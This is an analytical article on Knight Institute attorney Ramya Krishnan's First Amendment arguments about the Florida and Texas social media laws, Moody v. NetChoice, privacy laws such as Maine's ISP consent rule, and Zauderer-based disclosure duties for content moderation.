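# Ramya Krishnan on the First Amendment limits of platform and AI regulation

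## Krishnan, the Florida and Texas laws, and the Supreme Court cases

Ramya Krishnan is a senior staff attorney at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University ("the Institute"), a non-profit that litigates and researches free speech questions, and a lecturer at Columbia Law School. She works on how American free speech law applies to social media. Earlier she litigated constitutional cases for the Australian government. The Institute's staff profile, *Ramya Krishnan*, lists extensive work on the "digital public sphere". She has often written briefs defending privacy and transparency laws against First Amendment challenges, and has led a campaign for a legal safe harbor for researchers who study platforms. She also leads *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms*, arguing that Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what users post, also protects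 tools that let people control what they see on social media.

The First Amendment limits government, not private companies, so a user whose post Facebook deletes has no First Amendment claim against Facebook. But if a state orders Facebook to put the post back, Facebook may well have a claim against the state, because the order may override a choice about speech that the Constitution leaves to the company. Krishnan argues that the First Amendment protects some of a platform's choices but still leaves legislatures room to regulate. She and her colleagues made this argument to the Supreme Court in cases about two state laws passed in 2021.

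### Who wrote what

The Institute has made versions of the argument both with and without Krishnan. She alone wrote "The Pitfalls of Platform Analogies in Reconsidering the Shape of the First Amendment", which the Institute published on 19 May 2021. The essay discusses the problems with deciding platforms' rights by comparing platforms to something older.

That November the Institute filed an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case) in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Scott Wilkens, Alex Abdo and Jameel Jaffer signed that brief, Knight First Amendment Institute (2021). Krishnan did not, though they cited her essay and a blog post she had written with Abdo. Her name does appear on the Knight First Amendment Institute's Supreme Court brief of December 2023. The cover lists Wilkens as counsel of record, the lawyer who answers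 to the Court for the filing, and then Krishnan, Abdo and Jaffer. (A press statement of the same day, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *In Cases Involving Florida and Texas Social Media Laws, Knight Institute Urges* (2023), adds a fifth lawyer, Hannah Vester, whose name is not on the cover.)

The two briefs share whole passages, but their arguments differ somewhat. In 2021 the Institute supported the platforms' trade groups and opened its brief with the legislature's motive. Florida's definition of a social media platform excluded any company under common ownership with a theme park in the state, an obvious reference to Disney. Wilkens, Abdo and Jaffer argued that legislators had drawn the law to burden platforms they took to be liberal, and that a court could strike it down for that reason alone. In its 2023 Supreme Court brief, the Institute supported neither party and included no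 section on motive. The Institute therefore made the argument about motive without Krishnan.

### What the two laws required

Florida's Senate Bill 7072 and Texas's House Bill 20 both have must-carry provisions, which force a platform to host or show speech it would otherwise remove, demote or label. Both also have individualized-explanation provisions, which require a platform to tell a user why it acted against their post.

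Florida's must-carry provisions protect candidates for office and "journalistic enterprises". A platform may not ban a candidate, use ranking or "shadow banning" (quietly hiding a user's posts) on material by or about a candidate, or act against a journalistic enterprise because of what it has published. The Texas provision covers everyone. It bars a platform from "censoring" a user for any viewpoint, including one expressed off the platform. Because a great many posts express a viewpoint, the Texas rule is much broader, as Krishnan and her co-authors pointed out.

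Much depends on the word "censor", which both legislatures defined well beyond its ordinary meaning. Florida's definition covers any action to "delete, regulate, restrict, edit, alter" a post, and also to "post an addendum" to it. Under that definition, a platform that leaves a post up but adds a fact-check label has censored the author. The Texas definition lists "block, ban, remove, deplatform, demonetize, de-boost, restrict" and ends with a catch-all about discriminating against expression. It does not mention labels, but the four lawyers read the catch-all to include them, and the Supreme Court also treated labeling as something the Texas law forbids when it is based on viewpoint.

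### Levels of scrutiny

Once a court decides that a law burdens protected speech, it evaluates the government's reasons for the law. The strictness of that review depends on the kind of law.

Content-based laws, which turn on what speech says, face strict scrutiny: the government must show that it tailored the law narrowly to a compelling interest. The 2023 brief's leading example is *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida statute giving political candidates a right of reply in any newspaper that had criticized them. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In the *Turner* cases of the 1990s the Court applied this test to rules that made cable operators carry local broadcast stations, and upheld them as a way to preserve free television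 for the 40 percent of Americans without cable. (A third and more lenient test, *Zauderer* review, governs laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their services.)

So in one case the Supreme Court struck down a law that made companies carry speech they did not choose, and in the other it upheld one. Much of the dispute over the Florida and Texas laws is about whether this framework applies to platforms at all and, if it does, whether any regulation can survive.

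### How the appeals courts came to disagree

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), trade groups whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued in both states and at first won in both. Judge Robert Hinkle blocked Florida's law on 30 June 2021, the day before it was to take effect. FlaglerLive (2021) quoted his reason: "Balancing the exchange of ideas among private speakers is not a legitimate government interest". Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law on 1 December. He rejected the state's argument that platforms are "common carriers", businesses like telephone companies that must serve everyone. People Newspapers reported his finding that platforms select among users and posts to show people what "type of community" each platform wants to be.

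The appeals courts then reached opposite results. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit kept most of the Florida injunction in place. Florida had argued that platforms cannot be making expressive decisions about posts they never review. *11th Circuit's Ruling to Uphold Injunction Against Florida's Social Media Law* (2022), by the digital rights group EFF, recounts the judges' reply that the law was aimed at posts that platforms do remove or demote. Florida had also relied on cases in which the Supreme Court let government require shopping centers and law schools to admit other people's speech. The judges found those cases unhelpful because expression is the core of what a social media platform does, but not of what a shopping center does.

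The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, took a different view on nearly every point. On 11 May 2022 it let the Texas law take effect in a one-sentence order, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Paxton*. The Supreme Court restored the injunction on 31 May by five votes to four. The majority gave no written reasons, and Justice Alito wrote a dissent that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Reinstates Injunction Against Texas Social Media Law* (2022). Later that year the Fifth Circuit ruled for Texas in its full decision. According to the syllabus to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that content moderation is "not speech" at all, and that even if it were, Texas could regulate it to protect "a diversity of ideas".

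The two courts also disagreed about requiring platforms to explain their decisions. The Eleventh Circuit thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would burden platforms so heavily that they would moderate less. The Fifth Circuit thought platforms would only need to "scale up" an appeals process they already ran.

It is easy to overstate what the Eleventh Circuit did for the platforms, because it let some of the Florida law stand. Hinkle later listed its rulings in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026):

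| What Florida's law demands of a platform | Eleventh Circuit, May 2022 |
|---|---|
| Do not remove candidates for office | Likely unconstitutional |
| Do not rank or hide posts by or about candidates | Likely unconstitutional |
| Do not censor journalistic enterprises over content | Likely unconstitutional |
| Apply moderation standards consistently | Likely unconstitutional |
| Change the standards no more than once in 30 days | Likely unconstitutional |
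| Let users opt out of ranking, and notify them of this yearly | Likely unconstitutional |
| Explain moderation decisions to the affected user | Likely unconstitutional |
| Publish the standards | Likely constitutional |
| Give notice of changes to the standards | Likely constitutional |
| Disclose view counts | Likely constitutional |

### The two theories the brief rejected

By the time the cases reached the Supreme Court, each side had settled on a theory that would benefit it far beyond the case at hand. Florida and Texas argued that their laws regulate "conduct, not speech", so the First Amendment does not apply to moderation. The platforms argued that any law affecting their editorial judgment (their choices about what speech to include, exclude or comment on) must be subject to strict scrutiny, or is perhaps invalid outright. In 2021 the Knight First Amendment Institute had called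 these the "nothing" theory and the "all" theory.

Krishnan and her three co-authors rejected both the states' theory and the platforms' theory in 2023, partly because of precedent and partly because of the consequences of each. They argued that under the states' theory, a legislature could dictate what platforms carry, and companies could not build distinctive communities or deal with real harms to users. Under the platforms' theory, courts would almost certainly strike down even carefully drawn laws that protect users' privacy, hold platforms to their contracts with users, or promote competition and interoperability (the ability of rival services to work together).

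This account of what the platforms wanted is mostly fair. The strongest words the brief quotes from them, "per se invalid as intrusions targeting editorial functions", come from a 2021 trial-court motion and concern only the disclosure provisions of the Texas law. The lawyers allowed for this with a "perhaps". But the platforms did demand strict scrutiny across the board, and since few laws survive it, the practical difference from per se invalidity is small.

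In place of the two theories, they offered ordinary First Amendment doctrine. Moderation is protected because it reflects editorial judgment, and courts apply the level of scrutiny that fits each law. On that basis, they asked the Court to strike down both states' must-carry provisions and Florida's explanation duty, but to uphold Texas's explanation duty.

### The ruling of 1 July 2024

The Supreme Court vacated both appeals courts' judgments and sent the cases back because neither court had properly analyzed the kind of lawsuit NetChoice had brought.

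NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law in all its applications, not just as applied to one party. The Court has made these hard to win. In a First Amendment case, the challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its plainly legitimate ones. A court must first determine what the law covers. The parties had argued about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but the statutes seemed to reach further, perhaps to direct messaging and very different kinds of websites. The court must then decide, for each covered service, whether the must-carry rules intrude on protected editorial choices and whether the explanation duty unduly burdens expression. For example, a ban on viewpoint-based blocking may override Facebook's editorial choices in the News Feed but no one's in private messages. Finally,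 the court weighs the unconstitutional applications against the rest.

The Court observed that "no one has paid much attention to" the facial question. That included the Institute, whose 2023 brief goes through the contested provisions one at a time and has no heading that addresses the question.

All nine justices agreed that the judgments should be vacated, but they agreed on less of the reasoning. Justice Kagan wrote the opinion, and Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined all of it. Justice Jackson joined only Parts I, II and III-A, which cover the background, the facial analysis and the earlier editorial-judgment cases. That left a five-vote majority for the rest of Part III, where Kagan applied those cases to the platforms' main feeds and concluded that Texas was unlikely to prevail there. Barrett and Jackson each wrote separately. Thomas and Alito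 each concurred only in the judgment, and Thomas and Gorsuch joined Alito's opinion.

Jaffer, speaking for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called the ruling "careful and considered" and said it rejected the broadest arguments on both sides. He was right about the legal theories, but the Court gave no final answer to any of the Institute's questions about the provisions themselves.

### Back in the trial courts

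The Fifth Circuit returned the Texas case to the district court in 2024. In CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), the plaintiffs now argue that House Bill 20 fails even the demanding facial test, because the main feeds are "the principal things regulated" and the law's other applications are marginal. That seems a sensible way to meet the Court's objection. The complaint also says the Court held the law unconstitutional as applied to those feeds, which is a stronger claim than Kagan made about Texas's chances.

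In November 2024 the plaintiffs in the Florida case added a claim that the law is invalid as applied to their members' sites when those sites curate users' posts. Hinkle denied Florida's motion to dismiss in May 2025. Much of the argument was over the statutory term "social media platforms". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying the Motions to Dismiss and to Compel Discovery* (2025) explains that the term might mean social media as people commonly understand it or "all manner of internet services". Hinkle read it more broadly than common usage. A broader reading can hurt a facial challenge, because the law might be lawful as applied to each additional service it covers.

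Both sides then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial where no important fact is in dispute. On 18 June 2026 Hinkle denied both motions. Florida had argued only that the First Amendment does not apply at all, the same "nothing" theory the Institute had opposed since 2021, and Hinkle wrote that this was simply incorrect. He also thought the Governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that the law was viewpoint-based, which is close to what the Institute had argued in the brief Krishnan did not sign. The plaintiffs still could not win without a trial, because the evidence did not yet settle how the law's unconstitutional applications compare with its lawful ones, though Hinkle accepted that the provisions the Eleventh Circuit had faulted are unconstitutional in many applications. He applied the same standard to the new claim, which he treated as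 "quasi-facial" because it covered a whole class of websites and not one company.

Hinkle thought the consistency rule and the rule on candidates' posts were probably too vague to enforce, which would be a simpler reason to strike them down. The rule on candidates' posts forbids platforms from placing posts by or about candidates ahead of or below others, but every post in a feed is ahead of or below some other post. He noted that no platform could comply without shutting down. He left the vagueness question for trial because the same witnesses would be testifying anyway.

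NetChoice presented the order as a victory in *Another Blow to Florida's SB 7072* and said the law has been blocked since June 2021. That claim is too broad because the parties still follow the injunction only as far as the Eleventh Circuit approved it, and that court had lifted it for the duties to publish standards, give notice of changes and disclose view counts.

Hinkle had already set 8 September 2026 for any trial, according to the Ocala Gazette's *State News Briefs* (2025). After the June order, Atkins (2026) reported in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* that Hinkle would hear the case in September without a jury. The chronologies published by NetChoice and CCIA, in *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, both end with the June order, so the status of the Florida case in December 2026 is uncertain.

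## Which platform decisions are protected, and which rules survive

A court judging a platform law must decide whether the law overrides a choice the First Amendment protects and, if it does, whether the government has a good enough reason. Krishnan answered the first question more narrowly in her 2021 essay than in the brief she signed two years later. The Supreme Court then gave platforms somewhat more protection than either text had supported.

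### The 2021 essay

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Krishnan replied to two law professors, Genevieve Lakier and Nelson Tebbe, who had asked whether the First Amendment might require social media companies to respect their users' free speech. She doubted that the current Supreme Court would ever say so, and thought it more urgent to ask whether the First Amendment stops legislatures from imposing such duties. She objected to answering that question by analogy. Treating platforms as common carriers would permit nearly any reasonable regulation, while treating them as newspapers would make a law that targets them almost certain to fail.

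Krishnan thought neither comparison fit. Justice Thomas had recently likened platforms to telephone companies because both build infrastructure that connects people and some have a great deal of market power. She granted the similarity but pointed out that telephone companies don't moderate their customers' calls, while platforms remove posts in huge numbers and arrange the rest.

Krishnan first argued that platforms differ from newspapers because readers attribute an article in *The New York Times* to the *Times*, but nobody attributes a racist post to Facebook in that way, even people who blame Facebook for leaving it up. Section 230 partly explains this, but she also pointed to the companies' different purposes, since Facebook offers to "give people voice" while the *Times* expresses its own views. She made an exception for the warning labels that Facebook and Twitter put on misinformation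 around the 2020 election, because users probably saw those as the companies' own views.

A collection of other people's speech can still express something as a whole. The leading case is *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts could not make the organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group. The Court reasoned that spectators would see each marching unit as part of one expressive whole, unlike the unrelated programs on a cable network. Drawing on the legal scholar Oren Bracha, Krishnan argued that Facebook's News Feed lacks this unity, because users are unlikely to find an overall meaning in posts from their friends, pages and groups. She wrote that Facebook arranges the feed to hold users' attention and capture their data, not to convey a message.

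She concluded that platforms should receive protection only when their judgments resemble those of newspapers, which she expected to be rare. This would leave room for due process rules and transparency requirements, neither of which she thought could plausibly interfere with a platform's control over its own message. It would also help laws aimed at the platforms' business model. Platforms might resist interoperability requirements by claiming a right to choose what data they share with other companies' software, and they might say that a tax or ban on surveillance advertising burdens their ability to show ads to the people most likely to respond.

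Krishnan argued that even a rule that did intrude on protected judgment might not face strict scrutiny. In *Red Lion* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld rules that made broadcasters give airtime for replies, and said that differences between media can justify different First Amendment standards. The usual justification was that broadcast frequencies are scarce. Cable has no such scarcity, yet in the *Turner* litigation the Court still refused to apply strict scrutiny, partly because a cable operator controls the line into the subscriber's home and can silence a competitor "with a mere flick of the switch". Krishnan argued that Facebook, and to a lesser extent Twitter, have similar gatekeeping power. She thought their opacity and their surveillance of users might call for a standard even more permissive of regulation.

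### Editorial judgment in the 2023 brief

The Knight First Amendment Institute's Supreme Court brief starts with the cases on editorial judgment. It cites *Tornillo*, the right-of-reply case, for the principle that choosing what goes into a newspaper is protected expression. Later cases extend this principle to other speakers. In *Pacific Gas* (1986), a utility mailed its own newsletter with its bills, and California ordered it to include material from a consumer group that disagreed with it. The Court ruled for the utility. *Turner* recognized the editorial discretion of cable operators, and *Hurley* recognized that of parade organizers.

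The lawyers gave two reasons for this protection. It respects a speaker's control over its own speech, and it keeps the government from distorting public debate. The second matters a good deal for platforms because it can apply even if no reader thinks Facebook agrees with the posts it carries.

They then found editorial judgment in at least two things platforms do. The first is writing and enforcing community standards, the rules about what users may post. A platform that bans a category of content has judged that content's value relative to other content, and together these judgments give the service its expressive character. The second is attaching warning labels to posts. The platform writes the label itself, so the lawyers compared it to a newspaper editorial and added that a label would be protected speech even if it involved no editorial judgment.

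But the First Amendment does not protect everything a platform does. The lawyers cited a 1937 case in which the National Labor Relations Board had ordered the Associated Press to rehire an editor it had fired for union activity. The Supreme Court upheld the order because rehiring him did not limit the AP's freedom to publish the news as it saw fit. A court should therefore ask whether the company exercises editorial judgment in the specific activity the law regulates, not whether it is an editor in general.

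If the activity is editorial, the next question is whether the law is content-based. The statute in *Tornillo* was content-based because only a newspaper's criticism of a candidate triggered the right of reply. The rule in *Pacific Gas* was also content-based, even though nothing the utility said triggered it, because California gave access only to a group with opposing views. *Hurley* does not expressly apply strict scrutiny, and the lawyers claimed only that the Court had "suggested as much".

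*Turner* came out differently because the duty to carry local stations did not depend on the cable operator's own message and was not meant to counterbalance it. The Court also noted that subscribers would not attribute the broadcasters' speech to the operator, so the operator would not have to change its own message to disown theirs. This lack of attribution helped the government get a less demanding test, but the First Amendment still applied to cable operators.

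The brief also describes how platforms differ from newspapers. The *Times* publishes roughly 150 articles online each day, while Facebook users share more than a billion stories. Newspapers choose nearly everything they print, whereas platforms publish nearly everything their standards do not forbid. The four lawyers thought these differences could affect whether an activity is editorial, how much a given law burdens it, and how strong the government's reasons for the law are.

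### Why the must-carry provisions fail

The lawyers did not say whether the must-carry provisions are content-based, because they thought the provisions would fail even intermediate scrutiny. Florida and Texas had borrowed from *Turner* the justification that the public should have access to a multiplicity of information sources. The lawyers accepted that this interest is of the "highest order". But *Turner* also requires a government to do more than assert that a problem exists. In that case, the federal government had shown that cable operators' anticompetitive practices threatened the survival of broadcast television, while the states made no comparable showing about platforms.

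The provisions were also badly tailored. Both laws restrict labels, but neither state had offered a justification for that, and it is hard to think of one. A labeled post stays up, so readers get both the user's speech and the platform's comment on it. Banning labels leaves them with less information. That seems to me the wrong sort of rule for a state that wants readers to have more sources, and the lawyers were right to call it the most significant failure of tailoring.

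However, the objection to the label ban does not defeat the rule against removing posts, because a legislature could drop the ban on labels and keep the rest. The brief opposes the rest mainly on the ground that the states failed to prove a harm, which another state might try to remedy with a better record. In a footnote, the lawyers say they do not address Florida's consistency rule, its 30-day limit on changing standards or its right to opt out of ranking. They do ask the Court to strike down Florida's ban on using ranking algorithms for posts by or about candidates, although their account of editorial judgment discusses only standards and labels.

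### How the brief differs from the essay

The brief concedes more to the platforms than the essay does. In 2021 Krishnan thought that most of the platforms' editorial judgments differ in kind from a newspaper's, with labels as the main exception, and that only those resembling a newspaper's deserve protection. In 2023 she and her colleagues gave both labels and the enforcement of community standards, which covers a great deal of everyday moderation, as examples of decisions roughly analogous to the choices protected in *Tornillo* and the later cases.

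The essay and the brief use many of the same facts to support different conclusions. Krishnan had argued in the essay that users do not attribute posts to Facebook or see their feed as a single expressive whole, and that Facebook's curation therefore generally falls outside the First Amendment. The brief repeats that platforms are not "coherent speech products" and that users do not generally attribute content to their owners. But it presents these points as factors to weigh in each context, and the lawyers still treated the enforcement of community standards as editorial. The brief cites the essay once, in a footnote on attribution, and does not adopt its test.

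The argument for lighter scrutiny also changed. Krishnan had used *Red Lion* and *Turner* to suggest that platforms might need their own standard. The brief does not cite *Red Lion*. It quotes other cases for the idea that each medium needs suitable standards, but it uses the ordinary test, whether the law is content-based, to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny.

### The Supreme Court on feeds

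Justice Kagan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, used the same basic method as the brief. Requiring a company to carry someone else's speech raises a First Amendment problem only if the requirement would alter the company's own expression. A company may be expressing itself in one function and not in another. Kagan found that Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they apply their content standards to the News Feed and the YouTube homepage, at least on the early record before the Court.

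She explained that under the Texas law, platforms could no longer demote, label or remove a post because it supports Nazi ideology, encourages teenage suicide or discourages vaccination. Texas's solicitor general had told the Court that a platform could still remove every post on a subject, such as Al-Qaeda, but could not remove only the favorable ones.

The Fifth Circuit had thought it important that platforms accept most of what users submit. Kagan disagreed, citing *Hurley*, in which parade organizers had let in almost everyone and had no particular message, yet could still exclude the one group whose message they disliked. She also imagined a version of *Tornillo* in which the newspaper gave every candidate but one a right of reply, and said Florida still could not have overridden the paper's choice. In any case, the platforms exclude a lot of content. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook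 removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from the News Feed, and YouTube deleted more than 6 million videos in a quarter.

Kagan gave two answers to the argument from attribution. Users may well hold a platform responsible for the overall message of its feed, even if they do not think it endorses each post. More fundamentally, the Court had never made a compiler's protection depend on whether people attributed the speech to it. Nobody would have thought the Miami Herald endorsed a reply from a candidate it had just criticized, and the *Turner* Court saw little risk that viewers would confuse cable operators with broadcasters. Both the newspaper and the cable operators still had First Amendment protection.

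Kagan was answering the Fifth Circuit, not Krishnan, but her reasoning is hard to reconcile with the 2021 essay. Krishnan had relied on *Turner* for its lighter scrutiny, and the same case shows that a company can have editorial rights in speech that no one attributes to it. The brief is easier to reconcile with Kagan's reasoning. It said that attribution might bear on whether a particular activity is editorial, but it did not make protection depend on attribution. It also said that attribution might affect how heavily a law burdens a platform and how strong the government's reasons are, and Kagan did not rule that out.

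The Court and the brief differ more over the states' justification. Kagan, like the four lawyers, found it unnecessary to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. The lawyers thought the states had a legitimate interest but had failed to support it with evidence, while Kagan found the interest itself illegitimate. Texas wanted to correct the balance of views on the platforms, and a government may not change what private speakers say in order to do that. Texas would therefore need a different aim, because better evidence of imbalance would not help. *Turner* did not help the state because the rules in that case served to prevent the demise of local broadcasting. Kagan added that many other interests could justify regulating social media, and mentioned competition law as one way to protect access to information.

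The ruling's reach beyond content standards is open to dispute. EFF emphasizes that a platform does not have to be selective to any particular degree to be protected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, reads the opinion more narrowly in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, as protecting a platform's enforcement of its content and community guidelines. Both readings have support in the text. Kagan expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to how users behave, so Krishnan's point about a feed built to hold attention may still matter for some services.

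### Masnick's objection

The Institute has long warned that the platforms' theory would endanger much better laws than those of Florida and Texas. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology news site Techdirt, disputed this on the site in *No, The Arguments Against Florida's & Texas' Content Moderation Bills* (2021). He was responding to the Institute's Florida brief, which Krishnan did not sign, and to a *New York Times* op-ed that Simple Justice's *With 1st Amendment Friends Like These* (2021) credits to Jaffer.

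According to the op-ed, the companies wanted courts to strike down any law that burdens their editorial judgment, however slightly. Such a rule would make it hard to require even modest transparency, give researchers access to data, or limit what information companies collect and how they use it. The op-ed also argued that the First Amendment should apply differently to platforms and newspapers because they exercise editorial judgment differently.

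Masnick thought that last step was a mistake. He argued that newspapers and platforms make different editorial choices because the First Amendment leaves them free to, so the differences do not justify giving platforms less protection. In his view, protection depends on whether the activity is expressive. He said a privacy law would raise a First Amendment problem only if it interfered with editorial decisions, and the United States already has privacy laws that do not. He noted that courts had rejected Verizon's claim that net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, violated its First Amendment rights. He concluded that courts can tell a real speech claim from an attempt to protect a business model.

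Masnick and the Institute agree more than this suggests. In its 2023 brief, the Institute also asked whether the specific activity is editorial, as Kagan did in her opinion. They disagree about laws that do affect editorial judgment. Masnick treated these as largely forbidden, while the Institute thinks some should survive, as the cable rules did in *Turner*. Masnick also partly confirmed the Institute's prediction about transparency. He believed the First Amendment should bar governments from forcing platforms to explain their moderation decisions, though he considered this a good result.

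In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog Notice & Comment, Kyle Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein described NetChoice as equating moderation with a newspaper's editorial discretion and treating state regulation of either as anathema. Their description supports the Institute's account of the theory's breadth, but it doesn't settle whether courts would extend the theory to privacy. Masnick's net neutrality example is less reassuring than it was, because Kagan's opinion quotes with approval the dissent Brett Kavanaugh wrote in that litigation as an appeals court judge.

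### Krishnan's defense of privacy laws

Krishnan had already worked on the privacy question in 2020, as lead counsel on the Knight First Amendment Institute's amicus brief defending a Maine law. The law requires internet service providers to get customers' consent before using, selling or disclosing their personal information, and the providers challenged it as a restriction on speech. Krishnan wrote the brief with Leena Charlton, Abdo and Jaffer.

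The lawyers argued that Maine's law regulates a commercial transaction rather than speech. A person who takes a laptop to a repair shop hands over everything on the hard drive, but she isn't trying to tell the shop anything. An internet customer likewise gives her provider the addresses of the websites she visits because the provider needs them to route her traffic. The lawyers proposed that courts decide whether such an exchange is speech by looking at its "social meaning". Courts would consider whether it belongs to a recognized medium of expression, whether anyone intends or is likely to understand a message, whether it informs the public, whether one party has to rely on the other, and whether it serves a purpose unrelated to expression. The lawyers added that Maine's law would plainly pass if the court instead applied the test for laws that burden expression only incidentally.

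The main precedent against them was *Sorrell* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's restrictions on selling and using records of what doctors prescribe. The Court wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krishnan and her colleagues read the decision as resting on viewpoint discrimination, because Vermont had set out to weaken the marketing of brand-name drugs. They warned that if every exchange of data were speech, companies could challenge the confidentiality rules that bind hospitals, schools and banks. Weak privacy protection can also discourage people from speaking. The brief cites a survey in which 57 percent of Americans without broadband worried about their privacy online.

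The hardest part of the argument is deciding which exchange to examine. A customer may express nothing to her provider, but the provider wants to sell information about her to advertisers, which looks more like the dissemination of information in *Sorrell*. In an interview on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *ACA Connects v. Frey* page, Krishnan acknowledged that the law burdens the provider's later use of the data, but said that it focuses on the terms on which the provider obtains the data. That reasonably describes a consent rule, though the burden on later use remains. In July 2020, the district court denied the providers judgment on the pleadings, including on their First Amendment claim, according to the Institute's summary of the case.

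Jaffer and Krishnan made a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Clearview AI's First Amendment Theory Threatens Privacy—and Free Speech, Too*. Clearview had scraped 3 billion images from the internet for a facial recognition app, and people sued it under an Illinois law on biometric data. The company replied that its judgment about which information was most useful to users was "editorial", like a newspaper's. The Institute feared this kind of claim, and Masnick expected courts to see through it.

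Jaffer and Krishnan admitted that it is difficult to say why Clearview's scraping should have less protection than a journalist's. They were inclined to think extracting biometric data is not expression, since it belongs to no recognized medium and is not intended to inform public debate. Even if it is speech, they argued, a privacy law can protect speech too, for instance by stopping an app from identifying everyone at a protest. They said a court should therefore ask whether the law reasonably balances the interests on both sides, and they thought the Illinois law did. However, that law has no exception for journalism, and a reporter might be able to challenge its application to a particular investigation.

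## Disclosure rules, from moderation notices to AI training data

A disclosure law makes a company speak, while a privacy law like Maine's limits what the company may do with information. Courts usually treat laws that dictate what someone must say as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Krishnan and her three co-authors relied on that case when they asked the Supreme Court to uphold Texas's explanation requirement and strike down Florida's.

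In her 2021 essay, Krishnan doubted that transparency requirements could plausibly interfere with a platform's control over its own message. By 2023, she and her colleagues accepted that a badly drafted requirement could, so they needed a way to tell which requirements were tolerable.

### The contingency-fee rule

*Zauderer* concerned lawyers who advertised that they worked for a contingency fee, which a client owes only if the case succeeds. Ohio required them to disclose that clients might still have to pay some fees and costs. The Court upheld the rule. It reasoned that Ohio had only made the lawyers provide somewhat more information than they might have chosen to, and had not stopped them from telling the public anything. The First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser's interest in withholding a plain fact is "minimal".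 But a disclosure rule can violate the First Amendment if it is "unjustified or unduly burdensome" and so discourages protected speech.

The platforms read *Zauderer* as covering only disclosures that correct misleading advertising. In its Supreme Court brief, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that the case covers commercial disclosures generally, because accurate information helps consumers whether or not an advertisement has misled them. This reading had good support. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court said it did not question "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products", and every federal appeals court to consider the question had extended *Zauderer* beyond deception, including the D.C. Circuit, which had at first limited it. Still, the Institute acknowledged that the Supreme Court had not yet considered how the test applies to disclosures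 about a company's expressive activities, such as moderation.

On their reading, a disclosure gets this lenient review if it is factual, uncontroversial and about a commercial service offered to the public. They thought Texas's notices qualified. A platform that names the rule a post broke is stating a fact, not an opinion. The notice also literally concerns the terms of the service, which users must accept by contract before they can post.

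The notices are less obviously uncontroversial, because platforms remove posts for hate speech and misinformation, and people disagree bitterly about both. The lawyers replied that a true disclosure is controversial only when making it forces a speaker to take sides in a debate and convey a message the speaker opposes. That happened in *NIFLA*, where California made clinics that opposed abortion tell patients about state-sponsored abortion services. Texas, by contrast, only requires a platform to say which of its own rules it applied.

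A disclosure that qualifies for *Zauderer* review can still fail it. The lawyers treated the undue-burden test as a sliding scale, under which the government must do more to justify a law the more it burdens speech. The *Zauderer* standard sounds more lenient, since a rule must be "reasonably related" to the state's interest in preventing deception. The lawyers relied partly on *NIFLA*, under which a disclosure should extend "no broader than reasonably necessary", and partly on a Ninth Circuit decision in which the court weighed a San Francisco health warning against its likely burden on speech. The sliding scale lets a court apply the same test to a line in a lawyer's advertisement and to a duty triggered by millions of moderation decisions, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict.

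### Texas and Florida side by side

The two states' explanation duties differ a great deal:

| | Texas | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| When a platform must send a notice | When it removes a post | When it "censors" a user, which includes restricting, editing or labeling a post |
| What the notice must contain | The reason for the removal | A "thorough rationale", and a full account of how the platform became aware of the post, including any algorithms that flagged it |
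| What a user can sue for | No private damages | Up to $100,000 per violation, actual damages and, in aggravated cases, punitive damages |

The number of notices a platform must send depends heavily on which actions require one. From March to October 2020, Facebook put warning labels on 180 million pieces of content associated with that year's U.S. elections. Florida's rule would require a notice for each label, while Texas's would require none because a labeled post stays up.

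The lawyers concluded that Florida's rule would require hundreds of millions or even billions more notices a year than Texas's. But the label count is nationwide. If Florida's duty covers only users who live in the state, who are about one in fifteen Americans, their proportional share of the labels would be around 12 million. Demotions and other restrictions would require more notices, but billions looks high for one state. Even 12 million notices about one kind of action on one platform would be a heavy burden if each must be "thorough".

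The lawyers understood Texas's rule to require much less. They took "explain the reason" to mean identifying the provision in the platform's terms of service, which software could do without a person reviewing each case. They thought it "not at all clear" that anyone could automate Florida's notices. Their defense of Texas's rule therefore depends on a narrow reading of a short phrase, and they defended the provision only as "properly construed". If a court decided that Texas platforms must explain why a particular joke counts as harassment, the burden would come much closer to Florida's.

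The damages in Florida's law make its vagueness more dangerous. At the statutory maximum, 10,000 inadequate notices would cost a platform $1 billion, and a court would decide only afterwards which notices were thorough enough. A company facing that risk might label and remove fewer posts. The Eleventh Circuit had ruled against the provision for this reason, and Krishnan and her colleagues agreed. The duty to explain would then change editorial decisions, much as a must-carry rule does.

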